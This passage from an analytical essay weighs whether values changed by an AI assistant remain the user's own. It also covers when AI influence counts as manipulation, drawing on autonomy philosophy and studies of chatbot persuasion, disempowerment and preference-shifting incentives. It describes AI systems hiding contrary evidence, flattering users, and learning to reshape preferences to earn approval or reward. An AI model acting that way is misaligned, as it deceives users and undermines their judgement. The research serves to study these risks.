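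In one of Christman's examples, a woman is devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. She has suppressed the memory. If recovering it would make her disown her devotion, her autonomy is in doubt. By contrast, someone may think their upbringing was too strict but still accept the person they became, and Christman counts the result as their own.

Suppose the persuaded user learns that the assistant hid the contrary studies, feels angry, reads the studies, and still thinks that killing animals for food is wrong. They would probably have resisted if they had noticed the deception at the time, so they fail Christman's original test. But they pass the later one, because they keep the value knowing how they came to have it. If the discovery instead made them want to be rid of the value, they would fail both tests.

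The default user might learn that the company put plant-based meals first because they were more profitable. If they are irritated with the company but just as concerned about animals, they pass the later test. The blocked user always knew about the block but may not have known that their taste for steak faded because they couldn't have any. They pass if they can accept that explanation and still stand by their view. The self-directed user is the least likely to find anything upsetting in their history, unless someone else had influenced them to want the change.

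Christman also requires that nothing distort the person's reflection. His examples of distortion include drugs, intimidation and an education that severely limits a person's chances to question what they have learned. So someone who gets everything they know about animals from one assistant may not meet his requirement just by thinking over what it has told them. Beth's approval of her new values also can't settle whether they are her own if those values guarantee that she will approve of them.

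Reflection can mislead people even when nobody interferes with it. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin but convinces himself, on reflection, that he feels only a friend's concern. The persuaded user might similarly disown a sincere concern for animals because they are embarrassed that a chatbot talked them into it.

### Mele: whether the influence bypassed the person

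Mele's own account does not depend on how the person would react. Roughly, a value is not a person's own if all of these are true:

1. The influence bypassed the person's ability to assess and control their own values.
2. As a result, they have a value that they can't realistically get rid of.
3. They did not arrange for this to happen.

All three are true of Beth. Ann may be just as unable to give up her values, but she developed them by using her own abilities. Mele has used cases like this to argue that people's histories also affect whether they are morally responsible for what they do.

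An honest argument doesn't bypass the persuaded user's judgement, because it works only if they find it convincing. Deception is harder to classify, because a deceived person still uses their judgement, but on bad information. A default can work without much thought, but the value is still the user's own if they could readily give it up. The blocked user's case depends on whether they just lost the craving or reasoned their way to a new view, and on whether they could now go back. The self-directed user's new value is their own, and would be even if they had asked the assistant to block meat, because they would have arranged the influence themselves.

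### The objection that nobody chose their upbringing

Parents and schools shape children's values before the children can judge what they are learning. If a value were a person's own only when they had chosen the influences behind it, nobody would have any values of their own. Christman accepts that "no person is self-made". A historical account therefore has to explain why Beth's brainwashing is worse than Ann's childhood.

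Christman argues that a value is a person's own if they can accept it once they understand where it came from, even if they didn't choose the influences that led to it. For example, someone raised as a vegetarian can learn that their parents never offered an alternative, think about it, and still not want to eat meat.

Mele's answer depends on what the influence bypasses. A four-year-old has little ability to assess values, so parents who teach kindness to animals bypass little and may help that ability develop. Beth had used her ability for years when the brainwashers bypassed it. Mele's test also rules out only a certain kind of past, so people don't need to have chosen their first values.

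Some upbringings can't be excused under either answer. If parents or teachers leave a child unable to question what they taught, the child may grow up governed by them. Whether an upbringing was education or indoctrination therefore depends partly on whether the child, once grown, can still change their mind.

Incompatibilists argue that people do not govern themselves if events outside their control determine their motives, whether those events are brainwashing or an ordinary childhood. If all our motives are determined this way, nobody governs themselves, including the four users. That may be true, but it can't help anyone decide which of the four has more reason to complain.

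### Oppression, dependence and self-trust

A person can reflect clearly, approve of their values and still seem to lack autonomy because of how other people treat them. In a well-known 1973 example from the philosopher Thomas Hill, a wife lives where her husband wants, wears what he prefers and invites the guests he chooses, and is happy to do so because she believes that serving him is her proper role. She feels no inner conflict, and she may have no hidden memory that would make her reconsider.

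According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some relational accounts of autonomy hold that people need self-respect and self-trust to form a point of view that is truly their own, and that others can prevent them from developing either. Experiences that involve no other agent can also damage self-respect and self-trust, so a user can lose confidence in their own judgement by using an AI assistant, whether or not the assistant counts as an agent.

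We would apply a relational test by asking whether the person feels entitled to disagree, trusts their own judgement, and could live differently without losing the respect or support they depend on.

The persuaded user fails if they have come to believe that the assistant understands right and wrong and they themselves don't. Even the self-directed user could fail if, after a year of asking the assistant what to think of each meal, they no longer feel able to decide without it. The default user probably passes, since putting lentils first hardly affects anyone's self-respect. A block is more worrying, because people who live under it for a year may come to believe that they can't be trusted to choose their own dinner.

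A person can rely on others and still be autonomous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers of autonomy see no necessary conflict between having close relationships and deciding for oneself what to do. Someone who gives up meat because their partner helped them see animals differently can still be living by their own values.

Some accounts of autonomy also consider the values themselves. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts accounts that allow an autonomous person to hold any values with what philosophers call substantive accounts, which require the ability to revise one's values in the light of reasonable ones. On a substantive account, the wife's belief that she exists to serve her husband is itself a sign that she lacks autonomy.

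A substantive account of autonomy risks treating people as non-autonomous just because we disagree with them. Christman objects that tying autonomy to objectively good reasons separates it from the decisions and judgements of real people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about Othello, who kills his wife because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. He may be too jealous to see the reasons against killing her, but he is still the author of what he does. We would have to settle whether eating meat is wrong to judge the four users by a substantive account, and the answer would count equally for or against all four.

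### The fox who stopped wanting the grapes

In an old fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain how adaptive preferences form. Without noticing, people stop wanting what they can't have, and this relieves their frustration.

This matters most for enforcement, because a block takes away an option that people wanted. If users stopped wanting steak because of the block, their contentment can't justify it. The company therefore couldn't show that the block does no harm just by surveying its users after a year and finding that few still want steak. A lack of complaints wouldn't show this either, because people will complain less the more completely the block shapes what they want.

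Elster separated adaptive preferences from two similar kinds of change. One is learning, in which people come to prefer something after experiencing the alternatives. The other is character planning, in which they deliberately shape their own desires. Drawing on the philosopher Colburn, Franklin and colleagues similarly argue that unconscious changes threaten autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. Learning and character planning don't have this problem.

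Elster's distinctions suggest three questions about a preference that arose under a restriction:

1. Could the person have had the thing they stopped wanting? If so, its absence can't explain the change.
2. Did they run down what they had lost, or come to appreciate what they still had? Elster thought that adaptive preferences usually do the former, and character planning the latter.
3. Does the preference reverse when the option returns? Something a person has learned should be more likely to survive.

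The persuaded and default users could still have ordered meat, so neither had to stop wanting something they couldn't have. The self-directed user was planning their character. The blocked user looks most like the fox, especially if they started calling steak overrated the same week they gave up trying to buy it. If they had instead come to love cooking lentils, or changed their mind after reading about farming, their new view would be more than an adjustment to the block.

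Adjusting to limits can also be reasonable. A runner who loses a leg and comes to care more about music than marathons isn't deceiving himself, and it would be cruel to tell him that his happiness doesn't count. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that we should judge them by whether the person endorses them on reflection. If adaptation alone made a preference suspect, almost everyone would have suspect preferences, since people's wants adapt to their income, their talents and the town they live in.

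Endorsement is a weaker safeguard when one party controls the limit and benefits from people accepting it. No one controls whether the runner gets his leg back, so no one can cite his love of music as a reason to withhold it. The food company, however, can lift its block at any time. The blocked user may be wise to accept the limit, and the resulting value may even be their own, but that doesn't give the company a reason to keep the block.

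### Changes that people can't judge in advance

All these tests assume that a person can assess the value in question. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences make this impossible beforehand, because they teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

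Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally between two lives in the usual way, a person has to judge how good each would be for them.
2. That depends partly on what each life would be like from the inside.
3. Before a transformative experience, they can't know what the new life would be like.
4. The experience may also change the preferences by which they would judge it.
5. So they can't make the choice by comparing how good the two lives would be for them.

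Critics reply that people can learn from others who have made the same choice. Paul answers that you can't learn from other people's reports how you will respond yourself. The critics can also say that many choices depend on more than what the new life will feel like. Someone who gives up meat for the sake of animals has a reason to do so whether or not they enjoy it.

Giving up meat isn't transformative for most people, who can try it for a week and go back. But they won't learn from that week what it is like to look at a Sunday roast and see a dead animal. Someone who comes to see meat that way may be unable to see food as they used to, and could not have known beforehand how the change would affect dinners with their parents.

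This makes the self-directed user's choice to care more about animals less decisive than it seems, because they could not fully understand what they were choosing. Asking them afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, because they will answer with their new values. It is equally hard to say what the other three would have chosen if asked first. Paul suggested that people facing such decisions ask whether they want to discover who they would become, and the self-directed user at least had the chance to ask this.

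### Where the accounts agree and where they part

All four users in the table are assumed to approve of avoiding meat now. The table leaves out Paul's argument, which is about what people can know before a change and is not a test of whether the changed value is their own.

| Account | Persuaded user | Default user | Blocked user | Self-directed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Own | Own | Own | Own |
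| Watson | Own if they would still defend it in a calm moment | Own if it is more than a distaste | Own if it is more than a distaste | Own |
| Dworkin | Own if the arguments were honest | Own if the default left their reflection alone | Not own if frustration produced the approval | Own |
| Christman (later test) | Own unless learning the assistant's methods would make them reject it | Own unless learning about the default would make them reject it | Own unless learning why the craving faded would make them reject it | Own |
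| Mele | Own if the arguments engaged their judgement | Own if they could readily give it up | Not own if the change bypassed their judgement and they can't undo it | Own |
| Relational | Own unless they now trust the assistant over themselves | Probably own | Doubtful if the block damaged their self-trust | Own unless they can no longer decide without the assistant |
| Substantive | Depends on whether the value is reasonable | Same | Same | Same |
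| Elster | Own | Own | Not own if they stopped wanting meat because they couldn't have it | Own |

The accounts disagree most about the blocked user, and much of that disagreement would remain even if everyone knew what had happened. Suppose the craving faded only because steak was unavailable, and the user learns this, doesn't mind, and keeps the new view. Frankfurt would count the value as theirs, and so would Christman, as long as nothing had distorted their reflection. Elster would not, because the block still caused the value. To choose between them, we have to decide whether accepting a value afterwards can make up for the way it began.

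## When AI influence counts as manipulation

The tests of autonomy are used to judge whether a changed value is the person's own, while whether an influence is manipulative depends mainly on its method. For example, an assistant that hides every study favouring meat has tried to mislead its user, even if the user never changes their mind. Philosophers disagree about which methods are manipulative.

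Three versions of the food app show where their definitions differ. The first has a chatbot that argues against meat and leaves out the evidence on the other side. The second ranks a feed of recipes and videos to keep users scrolling, and the ranking has come to favour distressing footage from farms. The third opens on plant-based meals without explaining why.

### Hidden influence, bypassing, trickery and carelessness

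In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued that manipulation is influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions and is hidden from that person. Jones and Bergen largely adopt this account in their 2024 review of persuasion by language models, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reasons and evidence, so that people understand how their minds changed. On this account, the chatbot manipulates its users because they can't see what it left out. The feed and the default manipulate users only if they don't realise how the ranking or the menu affects them.

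Not everyone agrees that manipulation has to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, side with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who hold that people can know they are being manipulated, and how, and still fall for it. For example, a user may know that an app shows a photo of a calf whenever they open the steak menu to make them feel guilty, and close the menu anyway. If Benn and Lazar are right, a video feed that favours upsetting videos could still be manipulative even if a label told users so.

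On an older view, manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason, as a subliminal message would. This fits the default well if users accept whatever appears first without thinking, but it fits the chatbot badly, because its users do reason, though from a biased selection of evidence. Many harmless influences, such as soft music in a restaurant, also bypass reason, so bypassing reason isn't enough to make an influence manipulative.

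Robert Noggle's account, which covers both lies and guilt trips, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which someone tries to give another person a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as fear out of all proportion to the danger. In his original version, the influence is manipulative only if the influencer regards that belief, desire or emotion as faulty. A lobbyist who repeats a statistic he knows is exaggerated is manipulating his audience, but a campaigner who sincerely repeats it is just mistaken. The feed is a hard case for this account because perhaps nobody intended its users to feel more distress than the facts warrant.

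Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't require an intent to mislead. On his account, manipulators are careless: they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows people good reasons. The feed fits this description, since its ranking would favour the farm videos just as strongly if they were fakes. But the account may be too broad. It would also seem to cover a café owner who paints the walls a cheerful yellow to sell more cake, since that isn't meant to show customers good reasons either.

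| Definition | Chatbot that omits evidence | Feed ranked for scrolling | Unexplained default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative | Manipulative if users don't know what the ranking does to them | Manipulative if users don't notice its effect |
| Bypassing reason | Doubtful, since users reason about what they read | Manipulative where the videos work on feeling alone | Manipulative if users accept it without thinking |
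| Trickery | Manipulative if someone meant the omission to mislead | Not manipulative unless someone meant to provoke unwarranted feelings | Manipulative only if someone meant it to suggest something false |
| Carelessness | Manipulative if the company chose the arguments only because they work | Manipulative | Manipulative unless the company chose it to help users see a reason |

### Systems without clear intentions

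Trickery and carelessness both depend on the influencer's state of mind, and it is unclear whether an AI system has one. Jones and Bergen report that some researchers think language models meet the conditions for having intentions, while others argue that the models only learn patterns in linguistic form.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Hal Ashton and David Krueger tried to make the concept usable without settling that debate. They discuss four features of a system's influence:

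- Incentive: would changing the person help the system do better at whatever its training rewards?
- Intent: does the system behave as if it were pursuing that change, or is the change a side effect?
- Covertness: is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them?
- Harm: does the change leave the person worse off?

Under their definition, a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Harm affects how serious the manipulation is but isn't required, since a system could manipulate a person for their own good.

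An incentive can exist without anybody wanting it. Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender system trained to maximise engagement has an incentive to change what its users like, and that it can predict them better by making them more predictable. Intent is harder to establish. Suppose engineers found that farm videos made users more anxious and anxious users came back more often. They could retrain the feed in a simulation where the videos got just as many clicks but didn't make anyone anxious. If the feed then stopped favouring the videos, it had been acting as if anxiety were its goal. If it still favoured them, the anxiety was probably a side effect.

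Jones and Bergen list three possible sources of persuasive or deceptive behaviour in chatbots: examples in the training text, rewards during later training, and instructions in the prompt. The source affects who is to blame. If the food company told its chatbot to hide contrary studies, the company's intention is enough for manipulation, whether or not the chatbot had any intention of its own. If the chatbot learned one-sided argument from advertising in its training text, perhaps nobody intended to mislead the user. Klenk's account would still apply if the company could have checked for this and didn't bother.

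### Whether a default is manipulative

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that some nudges exploit flaws in human decision-making, and so reduce people's control over their own choices even though every option stays open. For example, someone who orders lentils because they came first on the menu has not weighed them against steak. Luc Bovens had suggested in 2009 that such nudges work best when people are unaware of them.

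Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, reply that a menu has to begin with something. That is true, but it doesn't excuse every choice of what comes first. The company could list the dishes in random order or ask new users what they like to eat. Thaler and Sunstein also hold that nobody should use a nudge they would be unwilling to defend in public. This rules out the most cynical defaults, but a company willing to defend its menu to a journalist may still never tell the person ordering dinner how it was arranged. Bovens similarly distinguished knowing that an organisation uses such techniques from being able to recognise a particular one at work.

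Defaults can influence people even when they have been told about them. George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in 2015 with hypothetical advance directives, the documents in which people say what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form favoured one kind of care by default. The researchers told some people about the default before they filled in the form and others afterwards, then let them revise their answers. The default still influenced what people chose. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) found a similar result with real money. A default raised contributions to climate protection, and telling participants about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly reduce what they gave.

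These experiments are good evidence that defaults can work without secrecy. They don't show that people use their judgement, because someone can read a notice about a default and still not bother to change it. People may also keep a default because they take it as a recommendation from whoever set it, which Craig McKenzie and colleagues found in 2006 that people often do. Following a recommendation from someone who knows more can be reasonable, but not if the recommendation is fake. A user who assumes that a dietitian chose the lentils, when the company chose them for their profit margin, has formed a false belief because of the menu.

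A default is hard to call manipulative if users know about it, can leave it with one tap, and would not be misled by treating it as advice. If the company conceals the default's purpose, makes the alternatives hard to find, or exploits users' trust in expertise it doesn't have, the default is manipulative on most of the accounts above. The dispute remains open for disclosed defaults that work only because people are tired or busy. Experiments with more notices won't settle it, because the disagreement is about whether accepting a default out of inertia counts as a choice.

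Asking people what they want can help more than warning them about a default. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar (2016) found that disclosing a default left its effect largely intact, but prompting people to spell out their preferences weakened it. The food company could ask users what they feel like eating before showing the menu. If they then order much the same dishes as before, the default wasn't replacing their judgement.

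### Is a flood of facts rational persuasion?

A chatbot that answers every doubt with more evidence may still be manipulative, even though it makes its case openly and the person can reply. Much of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes, and Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion when someone selects facts to support a case.

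Evidence can only help people judge an issue if they can tell good evidence from bad. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

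Accuracy varied widely in these experiments. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The low correlation is therefore more likely due to a lack of time than to a lack of variation in accuracy. A 14-minute conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, so participants had roughly 23 seconds per claim even if they did nothing but check facts. The same people might have caught many of the errors with a search engine and a free afternoon, though in ordinary life they might not try.

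Relying on claims one can't check can be rational. Patients do it whenever they take a doctor's advice, and they are right to if the doctor is competent and honest. Likewise, if the food assistant gives a user thirty true and fairly chosen facts about farming, that is rational persuasion even if the user verifies none of them. Klenk would call it manipulation if the thirty claims were instead chosen because they tested well, with nobody checking whether they were true, even though they would look the same on the screen. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy depends on the people who build and deploy the AI.

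### What people notice

On the hidden-influence account, whether influence counts as manipulation depends largely on whether people are aware of it, and research on writing assistants suggests that they often aren't. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text as they typed, and the researchers had set it up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

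Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on societal issues, involving 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the position of the AI's suggestions. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. The information in the suggestions could not fully explain the shift either. People who accept a suggested sentence may end up arguing for the view themselves, much as the students in the dissonance experiments did.

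The warning result counts against the idea that a label is enough to fix manipulation. People who see a general warning learn that an assistant leans one way, but not which of their own sentences it changed or how much they should correct for it. The surveys took place soon after the writing, so they can't show how long the new attitudes lasted.

*Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, provides limited evidence for its conclusion that people can't accurately perceive a chatbot's influence. The study randomly assigned 266 US adults to argue with a chatbot that opposed their view, argue with one that also knew personal details about them, or read a static statement. Neither chatbot changed participants' opinions significantly more than the statement did, so there was little influence to perceive. Participants rated how far apart the two sides were and how overly agreeable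 the AI had been, not how much it had changed their minds.

Participants did misjudge how far the chatbot itself moved. With the standard chatbot, the gap between the two sides shrank by about 44% of the width of the opinion scale, mostly because the chatbot shifted toward the participant's view. Participants' ratings implied that the gap had shrunk by only about 29%. Someone who doesn't notice this shift may take the chatbot's growing agreement as independent support for their view.

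### Distorted value judgements in real conversations

Most users of AI assistants seek out the influence, unlike participants in experiments, who are assigned to it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people do this, using about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

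They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's own values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, that means how far a user hands moral questions over to the AI. Another Claude model rated each conversation that passed an initial filter, and Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

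| Level | What the conversation looks like | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps authority | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | About 1 in 2,100 |

In a typical case, someone describes a quarrel with a partner and asks whether they were wrong. The AI calls the partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and recommends leaving, and the user accepts the verdict. Users asked for such verdicts in almost all of these conversations and rarely pushed back. Anthropic stresses that these users hand over their judgement voluntarily, so they are not passive victims of manipulation.

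That is fair if manipulation has to be hidden or intended, but it is less clear on Klenk's account. An AI that condemns a partner after hearing one side of a quarrel is not showing the user good reasons, and if it does so because users like confident answers, it is careless in the way he describes. The classification's levels also depend largely on how much the user defers, so an assistant that pressed its own moral view on someone who never asked for it, like the food assistant, might receive a low score.

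Users seem to like these answers. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Training on such ratings could encourage a system to take over people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested this by having a model write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, then having one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training, pick the best. This selection did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

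The rates are rough. To test the classifier, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The model matched the label exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". Fifty conversations are far too few to measure the small error rates that matter for rare events. About 110,000 conversations passed the filter, and the rate of 1 in 2,100 implies some 700 severe cases. If the model wrongly rated 0.3% of the filtered conversations as severe, about 330 of those cases, nearly half, would be false alarms. The rates could also be too low, because in a test on rated conversations the filter removed about 12% of those that the full classifier would have marked moderate or severe for some kind of distortion.

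The researchers also searched for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user returning to say they regretted taking the AI's advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. In the rated sample, conversations that the classifier flagged as actual value distortion received fewer thumbs-up than average, which might suggest that people resent the distortion once they notice it. This evidence is weak because the researchers had no confirmed case of actual value distortion to check the classifier against.

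Cases may have occurred even though the researchers found none in the main sample, because they saw each conversation on its own and could not follow a person from one to the next. Someone who slowly came to judge their friends by the AI's standards would have no reason to complain about it to the AI, and might be pleased that everything seemed clearer.

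## Whose endorsement counts, and how to test for it

Someone who has come to judge right and wrong by an assistant's standards will probably approve of those standards. Asking users afterwards whether they are happy with how they changed is therefore a weak check, because the influence produced their approval along with their values, as in Beth's case. Asking them beforehand is also a weak check, because they will judge the change by values they may be about to give up for good reasons.

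### One life, two ratings

Suppose a user who enjoys meat rates their life 6 out of 10, and would still rate it 6 next year if nobody influenced them. If the assistant turns them into a committed vegetarian, their current self would rate that life 2, because it means giving up family barbecues for a cause they don't care about. Their vegetarian self would rate it 9.

| | Earlier self's rating | Later self's rating | Sum |
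|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Changed | 2 | 9 | 11 |

A company should change the user if it serves the later self (9 against 6), but not if it serves the earlier self (2 against 6). Adding the ratings favors leaving the user alone by only 12 to 11, and giving the later self's ratings just over a third more weight would reverse the result. Adding them also assumes that both selves use the scale in the same way, which nobody can check.

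Now suppose the user is a gambler and the assistant talks him out of betting. He might rate a life without betting at 2, and his later self might rate it at 9. The numbers are the same, but most people would now side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that changing the story in their own examples can make the same influence look desirable without changing the mathematics. We therefore can't decide from the ratings alone whose endorsement should count.

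### A formal model of changing preferences

AI researchers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system learns to collect as much reward as possible. There is only one reward function, so using this model means assuming that what the person wants never changes.

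Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The meat eater's case is "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

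In this model, a system influences someone if their reward functions develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best way of pursuing it influences someone.

How far ahead the system plans can decide the matter. Suppose the user lives through the first year of the change with their old values and rates it 2, then rates every later year 9. Over *n* years, the totals are:

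changed = 2 + 9 × (n − 1)

left alone = 6 × n

Over two years, the ratings total 11 if the user is changed and 12 if they are not. Over three years, the totals are 20 and 18. An assistant that chooses the higher total would therefore change the user if it planned three years ahead, but not if it planned only two.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible selves and can't return to the original after changing. If the changed self can be kept more satisfied on average than the original self ever could be, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable fix, because a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets the next click but leaves people disillusioned with its recommendations.

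### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The verdicts below come from applying each one to the meat eater over ten years, assuming that the user's values would otherwise stay the same.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Verdict | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self living through each moment | Change them | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
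| Final reward | The self at the end | Change them | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leave them alone | Can lock in a person's first views |
| Natural shifts | The selves they would have become without the system | Leave them alone | Can't help them do better than that, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, but the system may not alter how their values develop | Leave them alone | Often permits only inaction |
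| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | Leave them alone | Misses later costs |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every self they could become | Leave them alone | Often permits only inaction |

The final-reward objective gives the system the most freedom to influence people. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily, and it learns that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up eating badly and is truly content. The researchers compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge replies after reading them. Such training can reward flattery or hiding information if either wins the reader's approval.

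Serving the earlier self can also change people, though it may seem safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him writing even after he came to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows the system to influence someone only if none of that person's possible selves would rate the result below being left alone. From the options that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. The rule protects the meat eater, whose earlier self rates the change 2 rather than 6, but it would also stop the assistant from helping the gambler. Carroll and colleagues accept that sometimes only inaction will pass, and suggest that developers then ask whether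 to build the system at all.

The researchers acknowledge another limitation of the model. Its reward functions rate what the system does, not the change from one self to another, so a user can't directly express a wish such as "I'd like to care more about animals, but I don't want to be tricked into it."

### Judging the process instead

Nora Ammann judges a value change by how it came about, so she doesn't have to choose between the two selves. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of online posts, she argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate value changes or prevent legitimate ones.

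Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley keeps getting videos about jazz from a recommender system and becomes obsessed. Ammann judges such changes by how far the person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. By this standard, Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company's interests shaped what Finley saw, and the videos may have been hard to resist.

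Daniel's case also shows that a single low rating may leave out part of the earlier self's view. He didn't yet value jazz, but he had an inkling that it was worth valuing. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for the pursuit of such a value. A meat eater who feels uneasy when passing a cattle truck might rate a vegetarian life 2 and still want to find out whether the unease is justified.

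Preventing a legitimate change can also harm someone. Suppose a user who has ordered steak for years becomes curious about vegetarian food, but the assistant has learned that they like steak and recommends little else. The assistant has made their old value harder to revise, even though it hasn't given them a new one. Ammann argues that once a system pursues a fixed, explicit measure of what someone values, people pay less attention to anything the measure leaves out and are less likely to notice that the measure is wrong. If she is right, an assistant that tries to keep its users as they are isn't neutral.

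One of several objections from readers of the posts was that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't stop halfway, as when crossing a hanging bridge where stopping would be dangerous. If the person would approve of the change now and would still approve with more knowledge, it may not matter that they couldn't turn back. Ammann saw the appeal of this, but doubted that there is a single better-informed version of each person whose approval we could consult. She accepted that her standard would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but thought this was justified to avoid much worse outcomes.

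Another reader denied that people should want their most basic values to change, and held that what we call value change should only be a change in how people serve those values. On this view, giving up meat could be a better way of serving a concern for suffering that the person always had. This may describe some converts well, but it doesn't help when we can't tell which values are basic, and the reader admitted that people often can't.

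A third objection is that selfish and powerful people have always shaped what others value. Employers, for example, may have taught people to want career success more than the pay or the work could justify. Ammann agreed that nobody can judge value changes from outside their own history. Her standard therefore can't show that a person's starting values were legitimate. It is more useful for comparing two ways an assistant might change those values.

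### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin propose finding out what people want to want. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on good food. A recommender system that changed his taste would help him, while one that protected it would leave him with a preference he doesn't want. They suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask that person's permission before showing it. Film classification is a little like this, since it warns people about content before they watch.

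They also point out that a system could get around this safeguard by first changing what users want to want, then obtaining their sincere permission for further changes. For example, the food assistant might spend a month praising people who "keep growing" before asking whether the user would like to grow out of eating meat.

Franklin and colleagues argue that a weak preference about what to prefer, even a genuine one, should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who loves musicals but vaguely feels they ought to enjoy opera may be better off with musicals.

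In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence its users. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. We can't assume that the other 82% would welcome such influence, because the researchers categorized what respondents wrote, and the rest may not have thought to mention it.

A system that respects people's wishes about change must also recognise when people have changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preference, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate changes and random variation, which it may be right to ignore. The distinction matters because people often answer the same dilemma differently a week later without having changed their minds. If an assistant that orders food treated every unusual order as a new value, it would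 conclude from one bacon sandwich that a user who had been vegetarian for a year no longer wanted to be.

The company could try to avoid choosing between selves by serving whatever the user would want if fully informed. This works if, for example, the user wrongly believes that hens on a particular farm roam outdoors. But if both selves know the same facts and care about different things, more information won't settle which of them to serve.

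The company could instead hold the assistant to the standards of a good librarian or careers adviser. The assistant would admit that it is unsure what the user wants, help them explore, and avoid pushing them towards whichever life is easier to satisfy. Engineers might design it to treat the two lives as incomparable, so that it helps with whichever one the user is living and has no reason to move them to the other. People would still have to agree on what good assistance means, and a very reticent assistant might withhold an argument that the user would have been grateful to hear.

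### What durability can prove

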